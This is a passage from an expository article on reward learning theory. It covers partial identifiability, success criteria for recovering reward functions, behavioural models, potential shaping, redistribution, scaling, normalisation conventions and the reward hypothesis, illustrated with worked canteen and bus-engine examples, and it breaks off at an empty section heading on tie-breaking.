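# What counts as recovering the right values: success criteria in reward learning guarantees

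## Rewards, policies and the data from which rewards are learned

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from how they behave, or from their judgements about behaviour. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a task, with higher numbers for better events. A planning or reinforcement learning algorithm can then look for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The approach appeals to engineers because people can often demonstrate or recognise good driving without being able to write down a formula for it. Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives as examples a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer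 who records expert helicopter pilots.

The data seldom single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two different rewards may lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way. When that happens, no number of further demonstrations will separate them. Any theorem that an algorithm recovers "the" reward therefore depends on a success criterion, which is an earlier decision about which differences between rewards to ignore. The criterion needs to be loose enough for realistic data to meet it but strict enough to reject plainly wrong rewards.

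### States, actions and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The transition function τ gives the probability of each possible next state s'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each transition. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, so it completely describes how the agent behaves.

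A trajectory is an endless path through the process: a state, an action, the next state, the next action and so on. Its return G is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The policy value J(π) is the expected return from following π, with the expectation taken over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the transitions. From here on, "the environment" means the transition function and the discount factor together.

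To say which actions are best one needs a finer quantity than J. The optimal Q-function, Q⋆(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ maxᵇ Q⋆(S', b) ]

in which the expectation is over the next state S', and the maximum is over the actions b available there. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q⋆. This is slightly stricter than maximising J. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy can reach the highest possible J while prescribing bad actions in states it never enters. An optimal policy always exists in this setting, and where actions tie for first place there are many.

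A very small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let there be one state and three actions, each of which leads back to the same state. One can picture a canteen with three dishes and a customer who orders one every day. A reward function is now just three numbers, and a policy that takes the actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ has value (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃)/(1 − γ). Consider five reward functions:

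- A = (1, 0.9, 0)
- B = (1, 0, 0.9)
- C = (10, 9, 0)
- D = (1, 0.1, 0)
- Z = (0, 0, 0)

A customer with reward A likes the second dish almost as much as the first, while one with reward B likes the third almost as much as the first. Reward C is A multiplied by ten. Reward D ranks the dishes in the same order as A but makes the second much worse than the first. A customer with reward Z has no preference among the dishes.

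### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for a demonstrator who behaves optimally, and named degeneracy, where many rewards make the same policy optimal, as a key issue. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking the demonstrator's reward function to their policy. Most existing algorithms use one of three such models.

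Under the simplest model, the demonstrator is optimal, but this does not determine what the learner will see when actions are tied. If the customer's reward is Z, for example, every policy is optimal, including always ordering the first dish. A common solution is to assume that the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions with positive probability. An observer then sees a customer with reward Z order all three dishes, while customers with A, B, C or D order only the first. Skalse and Abate also discard the exact proportions in which a demonstrator mixes tied actions, since there is no reason to expect them to carry information about the reward.

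People make mistakes, though, and the Boltzmann-rational model allows for them. It turns Q⋆ into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σᵇ exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

The demonstrator can choose any action but is exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values. The parameter β sets how close to optimal the demonstrator is. When β is near zero, the choices are almost uniform, and as β grows, the policy concentrates on the best actions. In the canteen example, future rewards add the same amount to all three Q-values and cancel, so the probabilities depend only on the three immediate rewards. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

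| Reward function | Rewards of actions 1, 2, 3 | Optimal actions | Boltzmann-rational probabilities, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1 | 0.440, 0.398, 0.162 |
| B | 1, 0, 0.9 | 1 | 0.440, 0.162, 0.398 |
| C | 10, 9, 0 | 1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.00003 |
| D | 1, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0.564, 0.229, 0.207 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, underlies what Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular formulation of the field. Here the demonstrator maximises an altered objective. At every step they receive the reward plus a bonus α·H, where H is the entropy of their choice (a measure of how evenly they spread probability over the actions) and α is a positive weight. The policy that solves this problem again has the exponential form, with 1/α in the place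 of β, but it uses a "soft" Q-function:

Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ α log Σᵇ exp(Qsoft(S', b)/α) ]

The maximum-causal-entropy model replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum, which is higher when there are several good options than when there is only one. The two noisy models coincide in the canteen example but differ once choices have consequences. Suppose γ = 0.9 and α = β = 1, and someone must pick one of two doors. Behind the left door is a room where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Behind the right door, both actions earn 1. After that the task is over. The best continuation is worth 0.9 through either door, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks each half the time. A maximum-causal-entropy person picks the right door about 58% of the time, because a mistake in the next room doesn't reduce the reward there. Skalse and Abate give the example of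 a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections that could be missed. They regard this sensitivity to one's own future errors as a reason to take the model seriously as an account of bounded rationality.

Econometricians reached the same formula from a different starting point. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each option receives a private random shock at every step, and the person picks the option with the highest total. People's choices vary because their tastes change from moment to moment, not because they want to randomise. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, and if α = 1, the two models have the same Q-function and the same policy for every reward. Records of states and actions therefore cannot show which model is correct. In this case, the uncertainty about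 why choices are noisy does not affect the inferred reward.

All three behavioural models are simplifications, and using a wrong model causes separate problems. They also all assume a constant discount factor, whereas much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are more impatient about short delays than long ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to such demonstrators and find that their behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the correct optimal policy.

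The learner usually records a set of trajectories rather than the policy itself. With unlimited recordings the difference mostly disappears, but only for states that the demonstrator visits. The two noisy demonstrators sometimes take every action, so given enough time they visit every reachable state. An optimal demonstrator may never visit large parts of the environment. For example, a perfect driver never shows how to recover from a skid. The reward during a skid is then much less constrained, but it can't be so high that skidding on purpose would be better than driving normally.

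### Learning from comparisons

In the other main kind of data, a person sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. The learner assumes that the answer reflects the returns of the two. If the person never errs, the data amount to an ordering of trajectories by G. More often the learner assumes errors of the Boltzmann kind, so that the probability of preferring trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 is

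exp(β G₂) / (exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂))

Near-ties produce answers close to a coin toss, and large differences produce near-unanimity.

In this model, a noisy judge reveals more about the rewards than an error-free one. Let the stretches be single steps in the canteen and let β = 1. An error-free judge ranks the dishes 1, 2, 3 under both A and D, and repeating the questions adds no information. The noisy judge prefers the first dish to the second 52.5% of the time under A and 71.1% of the time under D. With enough repetitions those frequencies are known exactly, and we can calculate from them how much better the first dish is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the form of the noise. If a judge presses the wrong button one time in ten, however much the two options differ in reward, the answers show which option is better but not by how much.

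Comparing longer stretches of behaviour recovers some of the information lost when the judge makes no errors. At γ = 0.9, ordering the second dish twice has a return of 1.71 under A and 0.19 under D, while ordering the first dish and then the third has a return of 1 under both. The judge prefers the first sequence under A and the second under D, so this comparison separates A from D without any noise. What a learner can find out from comparisons therefore depends on which pairs the judge sees, and on whether they are fragments of behaviour or whole trajectories from a starting state.

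Less commonly, the data come from a judge who gives the numerical return of each trajectory or chooses between lotteries over trajectories, as in classical utility theory.

### What unlimited data leave open

Treating all these sources together requires two notions from elementary mathematics, the equivalence relation and the partition. An equivalence relation is a way of counting things as the same that obeys three rules: everything is the same as itself; if x is the same as y, then y is the same as x; and if x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z. "Has the same optimal actions as" is an equivalence relation, but "differs by at most 0.1 from" breaks the third rule because small differences can add up to a large one. Approximate success therefore needs a measure of distance. An equivalence relation sorts its objects into a partition, which is a set of groups such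 that every object belongs to exactly one. The partition also determines the relation, since two objects count as the same exactly when they are in the same group.

Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the learner would know after unlimited data. For an optimal demonstrator, f(R) is the set of optimal actions in each state. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it is the probability of each action in each state, and for comparisons, it is the probability of each answer to each question. If R⋆ is the true reward, a sensible learner ends up with some reward R' for which f(R') = f(R⋆). The data don't favour one such R' over another, so which one the algorithm returns depends on its starting point, its built-in biases or chance. The ambiguity of the source is the partition of reward functions that groups R₁ and R₂ together exactly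 when f(R₁) = f(R₂).

A success criterion P is a partition too. It groups the rewards that someone has decided to count as the same. Often it comes from an intended use: if g(R) is the thing one wants to compute from the learned reward, such as a set of optimal policies, then rewards with equal g are interchangeable for that purpose. The source meets the criterion exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are P-equivalent, for all R₁ and R₂.

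A data source meets a criterion when every group of rewards that the data cannot separate lies inside a single group of the criterion. One pair of rewards is enough to show that a source fails. For example, an optimal customer behaves identically under A and B, which rank the three dishes differently, so demonstrations by that customer fail the criterion "ranks the three dishes alike". Proving that a source meets a criterion takes more work, because one has to describe all the rewards in each group.

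Under this definition, the strictest P is exact equality, which only a source that reveals every reward value can meet. The weakest P puts all reward functions into one group. Every source meets it, even one whose output is always the same and therefore carries no information about the reward, so a guarantee stated in terms of this P would be true but uninformative. The criteria people seriously propose fall between these two, and it is not always obvious how close they are to the weakest.

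Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as that object. Suppose that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂), so g fails to distinguish any rewards that f fails to distinguish, whatever h is. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is every data source computed from it.

This explains why mistakes can be informative. The optimal actions are the most probable ones under a Boltzmann-rational policy, so we can identify them from the policy. Demonstrations by a perfect agent are therefore at least as ambiguous as demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational one. In the table they are more ambiguous, because the perfect customer's behaviour separates only Z from the other rewards, while the noisy customer behaves differently under all five. Again, this depends on the kind of noise, since a customer who orders the best dish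 nine days in ten and otherwise picks at random would behave identically under A, B, C and D.

Some pairs of sources are not comparable, meaning each separates rewards the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone. For example, noisy comparisons between the first dish and the third cannot separate A from D, because the difference between those dishes is 1 in both rewards. Noisy comparisons between the first dish and the second cannot separate B from the reward (1, 0, 0), because the difference between those dishes is also 1 in both. A learner with both kinds of comparison can make both distinctions.

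This framework makes two idealising assumptions. The first is that data are unlimited, so a source that meets a criterion may still need an impractical amount of data to get near it. The second is that the learner's behavioural model is correct, meaning that its f is the process that produces the data. Both assumptions favour the learner, so the negative results are firmer than the positive ones. If a learner cannot answer a question from perfect, unlimited data of some kind, it cannot answer it from a finite sample of the same kind.

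### Shaping, redistribution and scaling

The groups in these partitions are usually too large to list, since they have infinitely many members, but one can name the changes to a reward function that keep it in its group. There are three main kinds of change.

Potential shaping comes from a practical problem. Designers like to add small bonuses for progress so that a learning agent does not have to find a distant goal by chance, but these bonuses can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of positions, without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 from each round trip, without end, and the goal is no longer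 worth reaching. In earlier work by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle did something very similar, riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each transition the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

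R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

If the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, the bicycle still gains 3 for each step forward but pays 3 for each step back, and the round trip costs 2, just as it did before anyone added bonuses. The same happens with discounting. Take γ = 0.9, two states with potentials 0 and 10, and a reward of −1 for moving either way:

- Going out now earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and coming back earns −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −11.
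- The round trip is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−11) = −1.9, and before shaping it was −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

In general, the terms that shaping adds cancel along a trajectory. The γΦ(s₁) gained on the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount. It lowers the value J of every policy by the same constant, so comparisons between policies don't change, whatever the transition function. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the environment, no other additive bonus is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which all states have the same potential. In the canteen, which has a single state, it is the only case, so shaping can turn A into (6, 5.9, 5) but not into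 B or D.

S'-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, takes advantage of chance. Two rewards differ by it if, for every state and action, they have the same expected reward over the next state:

E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')], with S' drawn according to τ(s, a)

Say that an action leads to sunshine or rain with probability one half each:

- Rewards of 4 for sunshine and 0 for rain have an expected value of 2.
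- Rewards of 10 for sunshine and −6 for rain also have an expected value of 2.

An agent who must decide before knowing the weather has no reason to treat the two reward functions differently. Transitions with probability zero do not enter the average, so redistribution can give them any reward. All of this holds only for a given transition function. If the chance of sunshine rises to 0.9, the expected rewards become 3.6 and 8.4. Many textbooks define rewards on states and actions only, which leaves nothing to redistribute and hides the issue. That simplification is harmless as long as the environment stays fixed.

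Two rewards have the same optimal Q-function, Q⋆, if and only if they differ by S'-redistribution, a change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives E[R(s, a, S')] = Q⋆(s, a) − γ E[maxᵇ Q⋆(S', b)], so Q⋆ determines these expected rewards. The expected rewards also determine Q⋆, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. Skalse and colleagues express this by saying that Q⋆ determines R up to S'-redistribution, and they prove the same for the soft Q-function. All three standard demonstrators choose their actions using either Q⋆ or the soft Q-function, so by the inheritance argument their behaviour cannot reveal how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action.

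Positive scaling multiplies every reward by one positive constant:

- Ten times A = (1, 0.9, 0) is C = (10, 9, 0).
- A policy that orders the first two dishes equally often earns 0.95 a day under A and 9.5 a day under C.

Multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies every policy's value by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The constant has to be positive, since multiplying by −1 would turn the best policy into the worst. Whether the learner can detect this scaling from the data depends on what it knows beforehand. A Boltzmann-rational customer with reward C and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with reward A and β = 10. If the learner knows β, it can tell A from C using the probabilities in the table. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the customer has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

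### Which of the five are the same?

The answer depends on what the learned reward is for. Suppose the canteen picks a single dish to serve forever by maximising the learned reward. Then A, B, C and D are interchangeable, but Z is not, because maximising Z gives no reason to avoid the third dish, which is worth nothing to a customer with reward A.

Now suppose the first dish may run out. The best replacement is the second dish according to A, C and D, but the third according to B. If A is correct, the canteen that learned B then serves a dish worth 0 when it could have served one worth 0.9, even though B led to the best choice while the first dish was available.

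If the kitchen has to choose between the second dish for certain and a coin toss between the first and the third, D ranks the two options differently from A and C. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under both A and D, but the second dish is worth 0.9 under A and 0.1 under D. Rewards that rank the three actions the same way can therefore rank mixtures of them differently.

A and C give the same answer to all of these questions, and to any other that asks only which of two policies is better. They give different predictions of what a Boltzmann-rational customer with a known β will order. At β = 1, the customer orders the third dish about one day in six under A and about once in 30,000 days under C. They also give different answers when the reward has to be weighed against something outside it. If providing the first dish instead of the second costs an extra 0.5 a day on the same scale, a canteen should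 provide the second dish if it learned A and the first if it learned C.

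## Recovering the exact reward function

The strictest success criterion is numerical equality. Two reward functions count as the same only if R₁(s, a, s') = R₂(s, a, s') for every state, action and next state, so each group in the partition contains a single reward function. A guarantee that meets this criterion rules out every reward function except the true one. There are doubts about whether any data can make exact recovery possible, and whether anyone needs it.

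### How close demonstrations get

Demonstrations cannot meet it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far they fall short for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state and the action. Take the observed policy π and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces π and makes v the soft value function, which is the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonus from each state:

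R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(S')]

The behaviour does not constrain v. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free. The canteen has three rewards and two independent frequencies, which leaves one number free, so A = (1, 0.9, 0) and (6, 5.9, 5) lead to the same orders.

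Watching the same person in a second environment removes most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different transition functions, determines such a reward up to an additive constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduces the condition for two experts to a check on the rank of a matrix, and notes that policies alone cannot determine this constant.

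### Reading rewards from a judge's errors

Comparisons come closer to recovering the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge with Boltzmann noise compares all possible fragments of behaviour, the judge's answers determine the reward of every transition except those with zero probability.

The proof uses a single kind of question. Starting in state s, the judge compares a fragment that stops at once with a fragment that contains one transition. The first has no steps, so its return is 0. The return of the second is just R(s, a, s'), which we can shorten to R. The judge prefers the transition with probability

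p = exp(βR) / (1 + exp(βR))

Dividing p by 1 − p gives odds of exp(βR). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β then gives the reward itself:

R = (1/β) log( p / (1 − p) )

With reward A and β = 1, a canteen customer prefers the first dish to nothing 73.1% of the time, the second 71.1% of the time and the third 50% of the time. The formula converts these frequencies into rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.

The ranking determines only the sign of each number, which is the same under A, C and D. To infer the sizes from how often the customer errs, the learner must assume a particular curve relating error rate to size, and a different curve gives different sizes. Under the Boltzmann formula, frequencies of 73.1% and 95.3% correspond to rewards of 1 and 3. If the learner instead assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same frequencies correspond to about 0.62 and 1.67, which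 makes the better option 2.7 times as good as the other instead of three times.

Strong preferences are also hard to measure this way. Under C = (10, 9, 0) with β = 1, the customer chooses nothing over the first dish about once in 22,000 questions, and over the second about once in 8,100. A learner needs a very large number of answers to tell these rates apart.

Comparing fragments of different lengths determines the zero point. If all fragments had the same length, adding 5 to every reward would raise both returns equally and the answers wouldn't change. But at γ = 0.9, one order of the first dish and two orders of the third have returns of 1 and 0 under A, and 6 and 9.5 under (6, 5.9, 5), so the preference reverses. Whole trajectories never end, so adding 5 to every reward raises all their returns by 50, which again leaves the answers unchanged. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that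 noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined any potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential.

All of this assumes that the learner knows β. The probability of each answer depends on β only through its product with a difference in returns, so if β is unknown, the data determine only βR, and the learner again cannot distinguish A from C. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) handles the same problem with demonstrations by setting the noise parameter to 1 and interpreting rewards in the resulting units. One transition with a known, non-zero reward would determine β, but the learner would have to know that reward from a source other than the comparisons.

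### What the exact numbers are good for

A and C rank all policies in the same order, even after the environment changes. Yet if the true reward is A and success requires numerical equality, a learner that returns C fails, just like one that returns B.

The exact numbers do matter for some purposes. As the canteen example showed, the unit matters when someone has to weigh the reward against an outside cost. The zero point matters when the agent can stop. Suppose the customer can leave the canteen for good and receive 0 from then on. Staying is better under A, but leaving is better if 5 is subtracted from every reward.

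Cao and colleagues have a broader reason for wanting the specific reward. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policies around them change. A reward that only reproduces current behaviour may therefore predict future behaviour badly. This is a good argument against accepting any reward that fits, but it doesn't require recovering the reward's exact numerical values. The theorems of Cao and colleagues recover the reward only up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect choices in a task that never ends.

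### Making the answer unique by convention

Econometricians often still want a single reward function, which they get by normalisation. Kang presents the standard method, which comes from work by Rust and by Magnac and Thesmar. The modeller assumes that one action, called the anchor, has a known reward in every state, usually zero. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine.

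With α = 1, the reward then follows from the policy in three steps:

1. In each state, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their soft Q-values.
2. The anchor earns nothing now, so its soft Q-value is the discounted soft value V of the next state. It also equals V(s) + log π(anchor | s). Setting the two equal gives V(s) = γ E[V(S')] − log π(anchor | s), where S' is the state that follows the anchor. This equation has only one solution.
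3. V gives the anchor's soft Q-value, and step 1 then gives all the others. Subtracting γ E[V(S')] from each leaves the rewards.

If the third dish is the anchor, a customer with reward A orders it with probability 0.162, so V = 1.82/(1 − 0.9) = 18.2, and the method returns A. If the first dish is the anchor, the method returns (0, −0.1, −1) from the same orders. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by letting the modeller fix the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. Exactly one reward that fits the behaviour satisfies this condition.

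In machine learning, Fu and colleagues (2018) and Kim and colleagues (2021) studied when assumptions about the form of the reward make it recoverable. Cao and colleagues generalised their results, giving exact conditions for recovering rewards that depend only on the state or that stay the same throughout a task of fixed length. Such assumptions can be false. In the canteen, a reward that depends only on the state must give all three dishes the same number, so it can only describe a customer who orders at random.

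The anchor assumption does not limit which preferences the model can represent, so Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction". However, the rewards recovered under it may still be far from the true ones. For example, suppose a bus has either a new or a worn engine. Keeping either engine leads to a worn one, replacing it leads to a new one, and γ = 0.9. The table gives one possible true reward and the rewards recovered under two normalization conventions.

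| Action | True reward | Replacing fixed at 0 | Keeping fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Keep a worn engine | −3 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Replace a new engine | −10 | 0 | −7.3 |
| Replace a worn engine | −12 | 0 | −6.3 |

The columns differ only by potential shaping, so an owner with any of these rewards would behave the same way. But running a worn engine actually costs 3 more than running a new one, whereas it costs 1 more in the second column and the same in the third. These gaps are wrong because the true replacement cost varies between states, while the convention holds it constant. If the true cost had been 10 in both states, fixing it at zero would have added 10 to every reward and kept the gap at 3.

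A normalisation picks one member from each group of reward functions that the data cannot tell apart. Recovering that member "exactly" therefore achieves no more than finding the right group, which here means recovery up to potential shaping. The modeller determines which member is picked by choosing the normalisation. The true reward function is recovered only if the anchor's reward has been measured, and van der Laan and colleagues suggest using separate data with observed rewards to do this.

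For many questions, the choice of normalisation doesn't matter. In all three columns, if the bus starts with a new engine, never replacing it is worth 73 more than replacing it at every step. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that potential shaping doesn't change differences in policy value, so calculating them requires no normalisation, and one can even use log π(a | s) in place of the reward. The same approach predicts what a person would gain or lose if some actions became unavailable. But it requires the transition function and the discount factor to stay the same, since normalisations that agree in one environment can disagree in another. An economist may therefore use a normalised reward to compare maintenance policies for this bus, but shouldn't use it to estimate the cost of wear.

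### Whether there is a true reward to recover

All these results presuppose that the person has a reward function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what someone's goals must be like for that to be true. They treat goals as preferences between lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Five axioms turn out to be necessary and sufficient. The first four are those of classical utility theory:

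- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms give every history a utility. A step's reward could be defined as the utility it adds, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, rules this out. It requires that when the same transition t is put in front of two histories, the preference between the longer histories is γ(t) times as strong as the preference between the original ones, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Earlier events can therefore weaken or erase a preference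 about what comes next, but they can't reverse it. The discount may vary from one transition to another, so the constant discount factor in most reward learning theorems is a further assumption.

Bowling and colleagues also prove that the reward is unique only up to a positive scale factor. A and C therefore represent the same customer preferences between lotteries, and those preferences don't make either one the true reward. To recover the exact numbers, the learner must also match the unit that somebody chose.

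Goals that break the axioms are easy to find. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each type, they found tasks that no reward function on the given states can express. In a blog post about the work, they give the example of an agent that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and the reward cannot depend on that.

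Simple arithmetic shows the problem in a smaller case. A robot alternates between two corridors, spending equal time in each. It may keep left or right, as long as it does the same in both. Write LR for keeping left in the first corridor and right in the second. Each policy's value is a sum of one term per corridor, so

J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)

So no reward function can make both good policies worth more than both bad ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a result of this kind and shows that some richer formalisms don't have this limitation, including reward machines, which record relevant past events.

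*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all policies that take only permitted actions, with the permitted actions chosen separately for each state. One such reward gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. So no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would also be optimal.

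Bowling and colleagues trace failures like the corridor task to the fifth axiom. Keeping left in the second corridor is good after keeping left in the first and bad after keeping right, so an earlier event does reverse a later preference. Enlarging the robot's state to include the side it took last lets an ordinary reward express the task. Whether a true reward exists therefore depends on both what the person wants and how the modeller describes the world.

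Adding memory doesn't repair every goal. Suppose someone wants to earn as much as possible while keeping an expected safety score at zero or above. Let there be three outcomes:

- X earns 1 and has a safety score of −1.
- Y earns 0 and has a safety score of 1.
- W earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, but comes from a different history than X.

The person prefers an even chance of W or Y to X for certain, because the lottery is acceptable and X is not. If each option is then mixed half and half with Y, the lottery becomes a one-in-four chance of earning 1, and X becomes a one-in-two chance. Both are now safe enough, so the person prefers the mixture with X. This reversal, in an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, violates independence.

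One response is to give each transition several numbers instead of one, as *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) does for sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues point out that the added expressive power requires giving up at least one axiom. They also answer the objection that people are irrational by noting that a person can have rational goals and pursue them badly. A reward function can therefore still exist for that person, but this helps a reward learner less, because the learner has only the person's behaviour or judgements as evidence.

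### Success criteria without a true reward

A learner will return a reward even when there is no true one. Suppose the corridor robot's demonstrator keeps left all day on half the days and right all day on the others, so the records for each corridor contain left and right equally often. A learner that fits a separate action frequency to each state will infer that the demonstrator doesn't care about sides, and will rate LR as highly as LL. The complete trajectories would reveal the mistake, since the demonstrator never changes sides during a day.

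Most criteria require the learned reward to be equivalent to the true one, so they can't be applied when there is no true reward. The looser criteria can still be applied when a substitute exists. Checking whether a learned reward has the right optimal policies requires only a set of acceptable policies that fits the state-by-state rule. The reward of 0 and −1 can then stand in for the true one, even if no reward expresses the person's full ranking of policies. Checking whether the learned reward ranks all policies correctly requires that full ranking to come from some reward, and checking numerical equality also requires a unit and a zero point. Fit to the data doesn't require a true reward, because it compares the learned reward's predictions with what people did. But it is a weak criterion, since the learner that counted frequencies state by state in the corridors fit the data perfectly.

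## Explaining the observed behaviour

The loosest criterion in common use requires only that the learned reward fit the data. If f is the learner's behavioural model and R⋆ is the true reward, any R' with f(R') = f(R⋆) counts as a success. Every data source meets this criterion by definition, because two rewards count as equivalent whenever the source's data cannot distinguish them. A proof that an algorithm finds a fitting reward therefore shows only that the algorithm can search successfully. It does not show how much the fitting rewards differ from each other, which depends on the behavioural model.

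### The zero reward

Early inverse reinforcement learning used an even looser version, in which the observed policy only has to be one of the optimal policies. Reward Z, which gives 0 for everything, makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. Sharing an optimal policy also isn't an equivalence relation, because Z shares one with A and another with (0, 0, 1), but A and (0, 0, 1) have none in common.

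Ng and Russell met the problem as soon as they wrote down which rewards fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In the basic case the reward depends only on the state, so R and the values V are lists with one number per state. Call the observed action a₁ in every state, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities under a₁ and under some other action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation:

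1. Always taking a₁ gives V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the person takes, so a₁ is optimal exactly when it leads to next states at least as good as those of any other action: P₁V ≥ PₐV.
3. Substituting for V gives (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every other action a.

Suppose there are two rooms, and someone always goes to the first room or stays there. The condition then reduces to r₁ ≥ r₂. The rewards (1, 0) and (100, 99.99) satisfy it, and so does any reward that gives both rooms the same number, such as (0, 0).

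One could require the observed policy to be the only optimal one, which turns ≥ into > and excludes Z. Rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass, because multiplying a reward by a small positive number doesn't affect the inequality. This is a minor problem, since (0.001, 0) ranks all policies just as (1, 0) does. A more serious problem is that the stricter condition still admits both A and B in the canteen example, even though they rank different dishes second.

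### Rules for breaking ties

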